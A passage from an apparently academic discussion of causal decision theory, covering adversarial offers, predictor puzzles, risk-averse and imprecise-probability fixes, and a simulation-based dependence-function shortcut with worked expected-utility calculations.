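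This reply removes the bad recommendation but gives no alternative when the seller can predict everything. The buyer still has to do something, and declining is the only option that does not lose money on average. The method fails here because it judges acts one at a time when the buyer cannot make his choice unpredictable. Unlike in the wine problem, it is hard to blame the demand for a good ex ante policy, because on Monday the buyer himself expects Tuesday's purchase to lose money. Self-locating beliefs are not at fault either, because he knows exactly who he is.

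Schwarz finds a related case by Dmitri Gallow more puzzling. An agent holds one of three boxes, arranged in a ring, and can pay $60 to swap it for the next. An infallible predictor has put nothing in the box the agent will end up with, $100 in the one after it, and a loss of $100 in the one before it. Whatever the prediction, swapping leaves the agent $40 better off than keeping. But agents who swap always lose $60, while agents who keep their box lose nothing. Randomness doesn't help a causal theorist here, because swapping is better under every prediction. Schwarz treats the case like Newcomb's problem, as a set-up that gives causal theorists worse boxes.

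Another defence appeals to risk. Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren’t so easily frustrated*, discusses a similar problem by Jack Spencer and Ian Wells, in which an agent can take an envelope containing $40 or one of two boxes that contain $100 between them. If the predictor expected the agent to take one box, the other box contains the $100. If the predictor expected the agent to take the envelope, each box contains $50. An ordinary causal theorist always expects at least $50 from at least one of the boxes, and so never takes the envelope.

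Solomon uses Lara Buchak's theory, in which a cautious agent gives less weight to the chance of a better outcome, for example by squaring it. If the agent thinks there is a 50% chance that the predictor expected the envelope and a 25% chance for each box, a box is worth (0.75² + 0.25²) × 50 = $31.25, less than the envelope. As the agent becomes surer that it will take the envelope, the boxes look safer, so its deliberation ends in a mixture. With 90% accurate predictions, the mixture is about 85% envelope and 7% for each box.

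This defence works less well for the adversarial offer, which Solomon does not discuss. Under the same squaring rule, a box that contains $3 with probability x is worth −1 + 3x². A buyer who is sure the seller predicted he would buy one of the two boxes, and thinks each equally likely, values a box at −$0.25 and declines. But if he expects to decline, he gives each box at least a 75% chance of containing money and values it at $0.69 or more. If the seller is right 75% of the time and divides her errors evenly, he settles on declining only about 5% of the time, so he still usually buys a box and loses money on average.

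### Changing the theory or accepting the loss

Oesterheld and Conitzer consider two larger changes to causal theory. In one, the agent follows on Tuesday the plan it would have committed to on Monday. This avoids the certain loss of $0.20, because buying nothing is better than paying to cancel. It does not help with the original offer, which involves only one decision. It can also make the theory's advice depend on irrelevant choices. If an agent chooses whether to eat a peppermint the day before a predictor scans its brain, the theory recommends one-boxing, because the agent would have committed to one-boxing at the time of that choice. Without that earlier choice, the theory recommends two-boxing.

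The other change is to replace the single set of probabilities with several, and judge each option by the set that is worst for it. Box 1 is probably empty under one set and box 2 is probably empty under another, so the buyer declines both. The agent still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because taking both is worth $1,000 more under every set. However, this rule makes the agent pessimistic in general, which can also lead it to refuse good bets.

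Losses of this kind may also be weaker evidence against a theory than they seem. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, argues that for almost any two theories, there are cases where one does better on average than the other. He gives a sequence of choices where evidential theory predictably does worse than causal theory. Oesterheld and Conitzer had already conceded that a predictor can reward agents simply for using a rival theory. They consider the adversarial offer more serious because the buyer could walk away without loss and a seller has an obvious incentive to make the offer. This reply is strongest for agents that cannot hide their reasoning, such as a program whose code others can read.

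### Applying the dependence function to a single act

The remaining failure comes from skipping the transformation function and applying the dependence function F directly to the act, as if the agent had a policy of always taking it. This could seem natural when the agent supposes itself to be a predictor who has the agent's source code, because such a predictor might compute the agent's policy directly, without sampling any acts.

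Cooper and colleagues test the shortcut on an adversarial offer with four simulations. If all four take the same box, the predictor puts $3 in the other one. If all four take neither, it puts $3 in a box at random. If they disagree, it leaves both boxes empty. Suppose the agent takes a box with probability p and, when it does, picks box 1 with probability θ. Its ex ante utility is

−p + 1.5p(1 − p)⁴ + 3p⁵ × θ(1 − θ)[θ³ + (1 − θ)³].

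The first term is the price of the box. The second is the expected prize when all four simulations take neither box, and the third is the expected prize when all four take the same box. The best policy has p ≈ 0.046, with θ at about 0.79 or 0.21, and earns roughly 1.1 cents on average. An uneven split is best because it makes the simulations more likely to take the same box.

The shortcut rejects every uneven split. Suppose the agent favours box 1. If the agent is real, box 2 is more likely to contain the money, so it prefers box 2. If the agent is a simulation, the shortcut treats choosing box 2 as making the predictor put $3 in box 1, which the real agent is more likely to take. Choosing box 2 is better in both cases, so the shortcut rejects any policy that favours box 1.

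The uneven split is worth only about a hundred-millionth of a dollar more than an even one, but the shortcut also gives the wrong probability of taking a box at all. With an even split, all acts are equally good for a simulation under the shortcut, so only the real agent's preferences matter. The only policy that passes the shortcut's test in that case takes a box about 9.6% of the time and earns nothing on average.

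The shortcut leaves out the other three simulations. At the best policy, taking a box gains the real agent about 24 cents, but a simulated agent that takes a box will probably disagree with the other three, which costs about 6 cents because the predictor then leaves both boxes empty. With four simulations for each real agent, the gains and losses balance. The transformation function includes this effect because it averages over what the other simulations do. The error is therefore in the agent's beliefs about what its act would do if it were one of the predictor's simulations, and correcting them makes the best policy ratifiable again.
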